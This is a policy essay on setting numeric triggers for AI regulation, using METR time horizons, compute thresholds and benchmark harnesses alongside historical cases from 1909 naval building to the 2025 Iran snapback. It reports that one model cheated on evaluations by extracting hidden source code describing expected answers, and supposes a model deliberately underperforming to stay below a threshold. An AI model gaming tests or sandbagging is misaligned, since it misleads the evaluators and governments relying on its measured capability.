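Suppose a government sets a trigger at a time horizon of 24 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts to cheat.

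| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Silent |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| As success | Over 270 hours | | Fires |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, partly because it has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) said that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. If a model cheats on several of these long tasks, little data remains for fitting the curve.

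None of the three methods is obviously right. The standard method may underrate a model that cheated, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overrates the model, and discarding the attempts removes some of the most informative tasks. A government could write the standard method into its trigger, but anyone who disliked the result could truthfully say that METR doesn't trust the figure either.

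The difference is large even given how fast AI progresses. If horizons double every four months, they take about a year and a half, or four and a half doublings, to go from 11.3 to 270 hours. The interval for the standard method alone, from 5 to 40 hours, is equivalent to a year of growth.

Results can also vary this much without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan. People can solve all of the games, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

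A model's score on a game benchmark can depend on its harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness. A trigger set at 90 percent would therefore fire only if the test used the Provider Adapter.

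OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the trigger. A government that worries about what an attacker could do with a model should probably test it with the best harness available, because the attacker will use that too. A government that wants to compare American and Chinese models needs to test them under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress look faster than it is. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW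 itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. The rise is still very large, but a trigger based on the size of the jump could give the wrong answer.

### Lines that arrive early

If horizons double every *d* months, AI will reach a threshold set at *k* times the best current system's horizon in *d* × log₂(*k*) months. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach a threshold of eight times the current best in a year. With the doubling time of about seven months that METR originally found for the period since 2019, it would take 21 months. Even a threshold of a hundred times the current best would take only a little over two years to reach if horizons doubled every four months.

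Forecasters who know this still set their thresholds too low. In January 2026, when the best AI model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

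In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The old and new tasks may not be fully comparable. But if a government had set a 24-hour trigger in January, expecting to have until December, there would have been a case within weeks that AI had crossed it, and by autumn AI probably would have.

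Another forecast became outdated even faster. Researchers had predicted how hard a problem AI could solve without writing out its reasoning, also measured by how long the problem would take a person. Their median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the model was close to the limit of what the paper's tests could measure.

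A threshold can be right even if it is crossed earlier than expected. If a system with a 24-hour horizon is dangerous, it is dangerous whenever it appears, and the trigger should fire then. But the response may not be ready. In the opening case, the United States needs testers, a draft offer and negotiators before it can propose a slowdown. An early crossing is also a problem if the drafters chose 24 hours only because it seemed far away.

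Setting the line very high doesn't help much. To last a four-year presidential term at four months per doubling, it would have to be 4,096 times above the frontier. If the frontier is a 40-hour week, that means tasks that would take one person about 80 years, and nobody could time people on those. (METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with its previous tasks.)

Drafters also can't assume that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress might slow down or speed up just because the tasks change.

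### When the proxy stops tracking the danger

Governments can't measure danger directly, so they measure something that usually goes with it. The easiest thing to measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and only required developers of models above it to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above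 the European threshold and below the American one.

The EU and American thresholds differ partly because the EU wanted to cover the most capable models of the time, while the American order was aimed mostly at the next generation. Neither threshold marks a point where models suddenly become dangerous.

Compute also becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability as developers learn to use it better. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A trigger based only on compute would therefore have missed a model that, in DeepSeek's own tests, performed roughly as well as leading American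 models of the time.

The EU's rule has some protection against a wrong threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold. The rule therefore falls between automatic response and free judgement, since it presumes a response but allows overrides in both directions. This flexibility makes it harder for companies to know what the rule requires.

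In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another proxy called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea but notes that it omits everything a model learns after its initial training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, though nobody who used both would think they were about equally capable. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is still much better than compute, since a lot of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

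Compute thresholds can miss a dangerous model, while time-horizon thresholds may cause false alarms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a horizon of perhaps a few hours, at most about a tenth of the work week that the benchmark suggests for Astra. The agents also succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing code to run finished models (25 percent).

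Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messiness of ordinary work because the tasks must be scored automatically. That is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warns that other skills may not have accelerated as much. Developers can easily check answers in programming and mathematics, and so train models to improve. In January, METR (2026) said that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

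The benchmark could still be useful for a trigger despite Naam's evidence. In OpenAI's data, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so performance on real work is improving too. A government that wanted an early warning might accept a measure that runs ahead of real-world performance, as long as the response it triggered wasn't drastic.

### Building up to the line

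Rivals have a reason to study a published threshold. In September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not get enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, which analysts took to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent.

UN inspectors reported that Iran had about 90 kilograms of this gas in August 2012, 167 in February 2013 and just under 200 that November. Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms by then, but converted much of it into a solid form used for reactor fuel. During the same period it installed more centrifuges, including more advanced ones, so it could have enriched uranium faster if it had decided to cross the line. An interim agreement with the United States and five other powers in November 2013 required Iran to get rid of the 20 percent stockpile.

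Netanyahu's red line covered only one stockpile, and Iran was able to get closer to a bomb in other ways while staying below it. Israel could still count the line as a success, since Iran didn't cross it. But Iran had begun converting uranium before Netanyahu's speech and had a reactor to fuel, so the line may not explain its behaviour.

American chip controls are a clearer example. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a data speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. This was legal because the chip was now below one of the two limits. Nvidia later sold the H800, a similar version of its next chip. The department closed the gap a year later by dropping the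 data-speed test, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of the chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

An AI developer could do the same with a capability test, for instance by releasing a model that scores just below the threshold and improving it afterwards. The model might also deliberately do badly on the test. Such gaming is a drawback of announcing the threshold, which the previous section suggested for triggers that add restraint. Governments can reduce it by announcing which ability they are testing while keeping the questions secret, as METR does with some of its tasks. China would then have to trust American testers or help write the test.

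### What happened to the central banks' thresholds

Central banks have probably run the cleanest test of numeric triggers. The unemployment rate has a settled definition, statisticians independent of the bank publish it every month, and no rival is trying to manipulate it. Yet the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve both abandoned unemployment thresholds in early 2014.

In August 2013, the Bank of England said that it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. It meant this policy, called forward guidance, to assure households and companies that borrowing would stay cheap while the economy recovered. The Bank could abandon the guidance if inflation rose, if the public lost confidence that inflation would stay low, or if financial stability came under threat. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank expected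 it to take about three years to reach the threshold.

Unemployment fell much faster than that, and by January 2014 the official figure was 7.1 percent. Companies had hired more people than the Bank expected, partly because each worker's output was growing so slowly. Investors began to expect an earlier rise in rates, the opposite of what the Bank wanted. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with guidance based on a broader judgement of how much spare capacity the economy had.

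The Federal Reserve had adopted a similar rule in December 2012, when it promised to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent and expected inflation stayed low. It said this was consistent with its earlier guidance that rates would stay low until at least mid-2015. Here too, unemployment fell faster than expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work. In December 2013 the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates low well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, and in March 2014 it dropped the threshold.

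| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7% | 6.5% |
| Unemployment when announced | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Expected to hold until | About 2016 | About mid-2015 |
| Bank drops the number | February 2014 | March 2014 |
| Unemployment falls below it | Early 2014 | April 2014 |
| First rate rise | November 2017 | December 2015 |

Both banks made the kind of forecasting error that is likely with AI, even though unemployment is one of the most closely studied numbers in economics. Low unemployment also failed as a proxy. It was supposed to indicate that wages and prices would soon rise too fast, but neither bank thought this was happening when unemployment reached the threshold. An automatic trigger at 7 percent would have raised British interest rates more than three years before the Bank thought it should.

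However, neither bank had an automatic trigger. Carney insisted that reaching 7 percent would only lead the Bank to reconsider, so the threshold was a mandatory review combined with a promise not to raise rates sooner. Both banks kept their word and held rates low for longer than they had promised. Supporters can reasonably say that the thresholds helped people plan at a difficult time and that the banks replaced them when they stopped being useful.

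For AI strategy, the Bank of England case is good evidence against deciding years in advance how to respond when a number is reached, and weaker evidence against using a number to start a review. But the Bank changed its guidance when the threshold was close and inconvenient, which is also when a government would be most tempted to change an AI trigger for bad reasons.

### What a rival can do, or how far behind it is

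A threshold can be absolute, such as "a Chinese system can carry out a cyberattack by itself", or relative, such as "China's best system is less than six months behind ours". American debate tends to use relative terms. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues for absolute ones.

His main reason is that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He thinks relative rankings lead to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. If both countries improve at the same pace, the gap could stay at eight months for years while China's systems became far more dangerous, and a trigger based on the gap would never fire.

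The argument for absolute thresholds is convincing for threats that don't depend on who is ahead, such as attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons. But absolute thresholds are the ones that become outdated as AI systems improve. Remler says that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. A threshold set at "contributes meaningfully" would already have been crossed, and would not help officials assess the next system.

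A relative threshold doesn't age in this way, because "six months behind" will still make sense in 2029. It may also be easier to measure. METR notes that errors are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models, since a mistake in the tests tends to affect all of them. But the gap has to be measured in months rather than points. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of constant size, so a ten-point lead may be large at one end of a scale and trivial at the other. To count the months, testers only have to find when an American system first did as well as China's best system does today.

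To apply a relative trigger, which depends on the gap between two countries' AI capabilities, officials would need to know about systems the other side hasn't released. China could hide its best model to look further behind, or exaggerate it to look closer. A government can also avoid the trigger by speeding up its own AI development, which is perverse if the trigger was meant to slow the race.

Absolute thresholds need good testing too, and the United States has been slow at it. Remler found that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after finishing the technical work. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release, but METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. A 72-hour assessment could catch an obvious danger but probably couldn't settle a close case.

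The choice should therefore depend on the response. Securing laboratories or warning hospitals makes sense once a system can do a certain kind of damage, whoever built it. The gap between the two sides matters more for an offer to negotiate, because each side's willingness to accept depends on whether it thinks it is winning. The trigger in the opening case uses an absolute threshold for an offer to negotiate, which may be why the president's advisers start arguing about the eight-month lead as soon as it fires.

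### Several indicators, ranges and panels

Using several tests protects against a fault in any one of them. Suppose the government in the earlier example has three tests with independent errors, each as accurate as its fixed trigger.

| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% | 5.6 |
| Any of three | 99% | 27% | 4.5 |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% | 2.5 |
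| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 9.8 |

Requiring two of the three tests more than halves the loss, while requiring all three makes the loss much larger than using a single test does. The laboratory in the opening case, which thinks a few failed tests matter a lot, is in effect asking for something close to requiring all three.

The improvement depends on the tests failing for different reasons. If all three measure programming, they will probably be wrong together, and the government will have paid for two extra tests that add no accuracy. More tests also give officials more results to argue about.

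Another repair is to use the whole confidence interval instead of a single figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Since October 2025 the pace had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A previous estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A threshold of 2 lies within METR's interval, so nobody knows whether Anthropic has crossed it.

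A government could start preparing when the top of the estimate's interval passes the threshold, and act fully when the bottom does. With the threshold set at a 24-hour horizon and METR's standard estimate for Sol, preparation would begin at once, since the interval runs up to 40 hours. If the interval kept its proportions and horizons doubled every four months, the bottom would pass 24 hours about nine months later. This two-stage approach partly answers Liu Chong's objection that no single threshold can stay valid. But intervals get wider as models outgrow the tests. With an interval like 13 to 11,400 hours, the government might be stuck in preparation until someone wrote harder tasks.

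Panels can sometimes reach a conclusion when measurements are too unreliable to provide one. METR trusted none of its figures for Sol, but it concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting whose participants preferred thresholds of roughly this kind, such as whether a system can automate research or work by itself for long periods, over academic benchmarks.

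The drawback is that people disagree about what the words mean. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, but said it wasn't checking compliance with any of the company's thresholds. After METR's longer study in November, Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising. Another reader could accept that progress had doubled and still not consider that dramatic.

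Even a panel's verdict on simpler questions can be hard to use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's November results, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, yet rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a trigger depended on such a panel, its drafters would have to say beforehand whether a borderline rating counts.

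A panel also needs evidence that the public may never see. The November report lacks most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This would be a serious problem between rival states, since China is unlikely to accept an American panel's word that an American system has crossed a line, particularly if the evidence is secret. A joint panel would be more acceptable, but its members might split along national lines, so the two governments would also have to agree on what happens when the panel can't decide.

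## What did states do when earlier triggers fired?

When a trigger fires, governments usually act, but often they don't do what they promised, or they do it for a different reason. In two of six cases between 1909 and 2025, governments followed the wording of their commitment. In the other four, they found another justification, carried out only part of the response, or denied for years that the trigger's condition had been met.

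In all six cases, people who already had strong views about the response had to decide whether an event had happened, often on incomplete evidence. None of the cases involves AI, but the same problem would come up in the opening case.

### Four battleships in a footnote, 1909

Early in 1909 the British cabinet was arguing about how many dreadnoughts to order. These battleships had made older designs look obsolete, and Germany was building them too. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, describes a long fight in which the Admiralty asked for six ships and then eight. Two ministers who wanted to protect social spending, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, would accept no more than four. On 24 February the cabinet compromised by agreeing to order four ships that year and to lay down another four by April 1910 if continued pressure from Germany made them necessary.

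The public wording was looser. The second four ships appeared in a footnote on page 226 of the Navy Estimates, according to Hansard (1909), the record of debates in Parliament. In *The Naval Situation* (1909), a letter to The Spectator, the naval architect Sir William White complained that the government had said only that it "may" order them. He thought ministers could have got either four ships or eight through Parliament if they had made up their minds, and he blamed the indefinite wording for the public alarm.

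Ministers feared that Germany had begun ordering ships ahead of its published schedule. In that case, Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 instead of 13. Britain would have 16 if it built only the first four ships and 20 if it built all eight.

The government alone judged whether it needed the extra ships. In a debate on 29 March, printed in Hansard's *vote of censure*, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said that definite information would certainly be a reason to build quickly, but that a lack of information might be one too. He conceded that good news could make the ships unnecessary. Germany had told him that it wouldn't speed up and wouldn't have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Grey accepted this in good faith but pointed out that it was a statement of intention and left Germany free to stockpile gun turrets. He wanted the two navies to exchange information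 about their progress. Germany had already turned down inspections by naval attachés because, Sondhaus writes, its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted to keep his latest designs secret.

On 26 July Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would build the second four. His first reason, in the speech printed in Hansard's *shipbuilding naval policy*, was that Italy and Austria had each declared a programme of four dreadnoughts. An MP then asked whether Germany had kept to what it had told the Foreign Office. McKenna answered that over three years Germany had laid down eleven large armoured ships to Britain's eight, and had started one of them early. Unless Britain and Germany reached an agreement, he said, Britain had to secure its lead for the future. Arthur Lee, an opposition MP who wanted the ships even sooner, noticed that McKenna hadn't said how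 far the fears of March had come true.

By the government's own account, nothing had changed. A week later, an MP asked whether the Foreign Office still accepted the German declaration, and whether it had received any information before the decision that suggested a change in German intentions. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909) records the answers as yes to the first question and no to the second.

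The Italian and Austrian ships were a rather weak reason to build the four ships at the time. When an MP asked in May whether Austria's plans made the four necessary, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had nothing to add (Hansard 1909). By March 1910 Italy had laid down one dreadnought, and McKenna had no official word that Austria had laid down any (Hansard 1910). Austria started building later that year and eventually completed four, so McKenna was right about the trend.

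Sondhaus concludes from the building dates that the German acceleration never occurred. German yards gathered materials early for two ships but laid down only one ahead of schedule, by a month. He notes that other historians, Arthur Marder and Peter Padfield, think Tirpitz was trying to speed up construction. Either way, Britain built its ships without new evidence that Germany had met the condition Britain had set for building them.

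The decision looks fairly wise, since Britain was at war with Germany five years later and needed the ships. The British debate also got Germany to reveal more about its plans, and Grey received the most specific statements after the debate had begun. But Germany got nothing in return, because Britain built all eight ships anyway. If China gave the United States similar assurances about a training run and the United States then accelerated for some other reason, China would have little incentive to be open again.

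### The escalator clause, 1938

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had much clearer triggers. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the conference, so they also needed to decide what would happen if Japan exceeded those limits.

The 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise automatically to 16 inches if any country that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan didn't accept it, and the limit rose on schedule. Unlike the Royal Navy, the US Navy had a plan ready. It had designed its new battleships to take either size of gun, and it changed to 16-inch guns that summer. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns, because waiting would have delayed its ships, so its King George V class went to war with the smaller guns.

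Article 25, which became known as the escalator clause, applied when a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits. Each member could then depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary for its national security. It first had to tell the other members what it planned and why, and consult them about keeping the departure small. So each government judged for itself whether the condition was met.

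Japan kept its shipbuilding secret. On 5 February 1938 the three governments sent notes to Tokyo about persistent reports that Japan was building, or intended to build, ships above the limits. They said they would have to treat the reports as true unless Japan explicitly assured them otherwise, and asked for a reply by 20 February. A week before the deadline, Japan refused to give the assurances. It said exchanging information would achieve little without limits on the number of ships, and that its silence didn't prove it was building oversized ones.

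On 31 March the three governments invoked the clause, citing Japan's refusal to answer, and on 30 June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Invoking it on that ground stretched the text slightly, since Article 25 required an oversized ship and they had only rumours of one. The rumours were true, as Japan had laid down the *Yamato* the previous November. The ship was to displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns, so even the new limit was far too low to match it.

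In both naval cases a rival's secrecy led governments to assume the worst. The British overestimated German shipbuilding in 1909, while the three governments underestimated Japan's in 1938. The 1938 decision looks wise, partly because the suspicion turned out to be right, but also because Japan had a chance to answer and the response was in proportion to the feared threat and would have done little harm if the suspicion had been wrong. An AI trigger could follow the same sequence. If satellites showed an unexplained Chinese data centre, Washington could ask China to explain it by a set date and treat a refusal as grounds for a limited response. This would work less well if the response were drastic, since a government may have other reasons for keeping a building secret.

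### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb, 1985–1990

In 1985 the US Congress tried to control the president's response to Pakistan's work on a nuclear bomb by making an aid cutoff the default. Pakistan was receiving a great deal of American aid because it was the main route for weapons to the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Under the Pressler Amendment, aid and arms sales would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one.

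The aid would stop if the president did nothing, but he also judged whether Pakistan met the condition, and the threshold was generous. In 1984 a Senate committee had adopted a tougher version that would also have required him to certify that Pakistan wasn't developing a device. The Reagan administration objected, and within days the committee replaced it with language about possession, a line Pakistan would cross later.

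Evidence that Pakistan could build a bomb grew steadily stronger. In early 1987 A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, reportedly told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb, though he later disowned the interview. Soon afterwards President Zia ul-Haq told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build one whenever it wished. Ronald Reagan still signed the certificate every year from 1985 to 1988, and George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1989.

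Their reason was a narrow reading of "possess". Reagan told Congress that the legal question was whether Pakistan had a device, not whether it could make one. Under that reading, a country that kept all the parts in separate buildings could be certified as not having a device. In his 1988 letter certifying that Pakistan did not have one, Reagan also warned that it might soon become impossible for a president to judge the matter with any certainty, which was probably true.

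In October 1990 Bush didn't sign the certificate, and the United States stopped both the aid and the delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had been paying for. American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan had made cores for nuclear weapons that year. The United States also needed Pakistan less, because the Soviet army had left Afghanistan in February 1989. It's hard to separate the effects of these two changes. Bush had signed the certificate in October 1989, eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, which is some evidence that the new intelligence mattered. But the war against the Soviet-backed government in Kabul was still going on then, so the United States may have still needed Pakistan's help.

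Whether the five certificates look wise depends on how much one thinks the Afghan war mattered. They kept the supply route open, and the Soviet Union lost. But Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Cutting off aid earlier might not have prevented any of this, since the cutoff in 1990 didn't stop the programme. The way the presidents kept the aid going is harder to defend. The amendment had no waiver, so a president who thought Afghanistan was more important could continue the aid only by certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. This gave officials a reason to interpret the evidence as showing no bomb. American officials would have a similar reason not to certify that an AI system had met a trigger if doing so meant an automatic slowdown they thought was a mistake.

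### China's nuclear test, 1993

President Bill Clinton set himself a trigger with a much milder response. The United States, Russia and France had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and he wanted a treaty banning all tests. On 3 July 1993 he extended the American moratorium until at least September 1994. He said that if another country tested first, he would direct the Department of Energy to "prepare to conduct additional tests" while seeking approval from Congress.

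This was the clearest condition of the six. China exploded a device underground at its Lop Nor site on 5 October. Seismic stations detected the explosion, and Beijing confirmed it. The White House did not make the available argument that China hadn't broken the moratorium because it had never joined it.

The same day, Clinton directed the department to make the country ready to test in 1994. He had also promised to seek approval from Congress, but he left that for a later decision. He said he would consider factors including how much new tests would add to the safety and reliability of American weapons, whether China and others responded to the call for a moratorium, how the treaty talks were going, and how American tests would affect efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1994 he extended the moratorium by another year. China tested again in June, and Clinton held no tests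 during his presidency.

This departure looks wise to most people who wanted the treaty. China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September, along with the United States. An American test in 1994 would have given every other nuclear power an excuse to continue. A critic could reply that China finished its test series without penalty, and that the treaty still isn't in force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. But it isn't obvious what the United States would have gained by testing, since it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and China about forty.

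Because Clinton had promised only to prepare, he could respond on the day without falling into a commitment trap and having to do something he didn't want to do. But for the same reason, the trigger put little pressure on China, which presumably didn't mind much if American technicians got a test site ready.

Congress had written a related trigger into law in 1992. It banned American nuclear tests after September 1996, but the ban would end if any foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, so the ban lapsed, but Clinton still didn't test. The trigger only made testing legal again, which makes no difference to a president who doesn't want to test. Likewise, an AI agreement that let the United States resume racing if China cheated would leave the decision to whoever was president.

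### The red line in Syria, 2012–2013

President Barack Obama's warning to Syria is probably the best-known case, and its wording is vaguer than most people remember. When a reporter asked him about Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, Obama said the red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He didn't say how many weapons would have to be moved or used, or what he would do in response.

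The first reports of chemical weapons use, in December 2012 and the following spring, were of small attacks. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It added that intelligence assessments weren't enough by themselves and asked for corroborated facts. This was reasonable after the false claims about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier, but it delayed the response. In June the White House said it was now confident that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising military support to the rebels.

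On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated that 1,429 people died. The attack met Obama's condition of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being used, however the phrase was read. Obama prepared air strikes, but on 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part. Two days later he announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for authorization. Neither chamber held a full vote, and authorization looked likely to fail. In early September Obama told reporters, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line", by which he meant the international ban on chemical weapons.

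Russia then proposed that Syria give up its arsenal. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September, and the Security Council endorsed it two weeks later. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Obama now justified not striking by saying that diplomacy backed by the threat of force could achieve more than the strikes would have.

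In a narrow sense he was right. Limited air strikes couldn't have destroyed most of the stockpile, partly because bombing chemical stores endangers people nearby. But Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Donald Trump responded with 59 cruise missiles. Critics also think Obama damaged America's credibility elsewhere. That is possible, though it's hard to show that any particular government acted differently because of it. He did face an audience cost at home, where members of both parties criticized him for years.

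On balance, accepting the deal seems wise to me only in comparison with the strikes on offer.

The 2013 disarmament deal removed most of Syria's large chemical arsenal without the United States going to war. But the vague wording of Obama's red line had made small attacks harder to deter, because Assad could find the line by testing it. A developer or a state could test an AI red line against "large-scale" misuse in the same way.

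### Snapback on Iran, 2025

In July 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and ended earlier UN sanctions. The resolution also included a way to restore the sanctions, called snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback they could veto only the resolution to keep them lifted, which would let the sanctions return. Russia and China, both permanent members, voted for this arrangement.

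The resolution let a single participant judge whether Iran had complied, so it mattered who counted as a participant. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. Washington announced that the sanctions were back, but almost all other countries ignored the announcement.

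On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, whose continued participation in the deal nobody doubted, notified the Council that Iran was in breach. Iran had more than 40 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed, and had enriched some of it to 60 percent, when the limit was 3.67 percent. The three governments had offered to postpone snapback if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. They didn't think Iran had done enough, and they were short of time because the snapback power would expire on 18 October.

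On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

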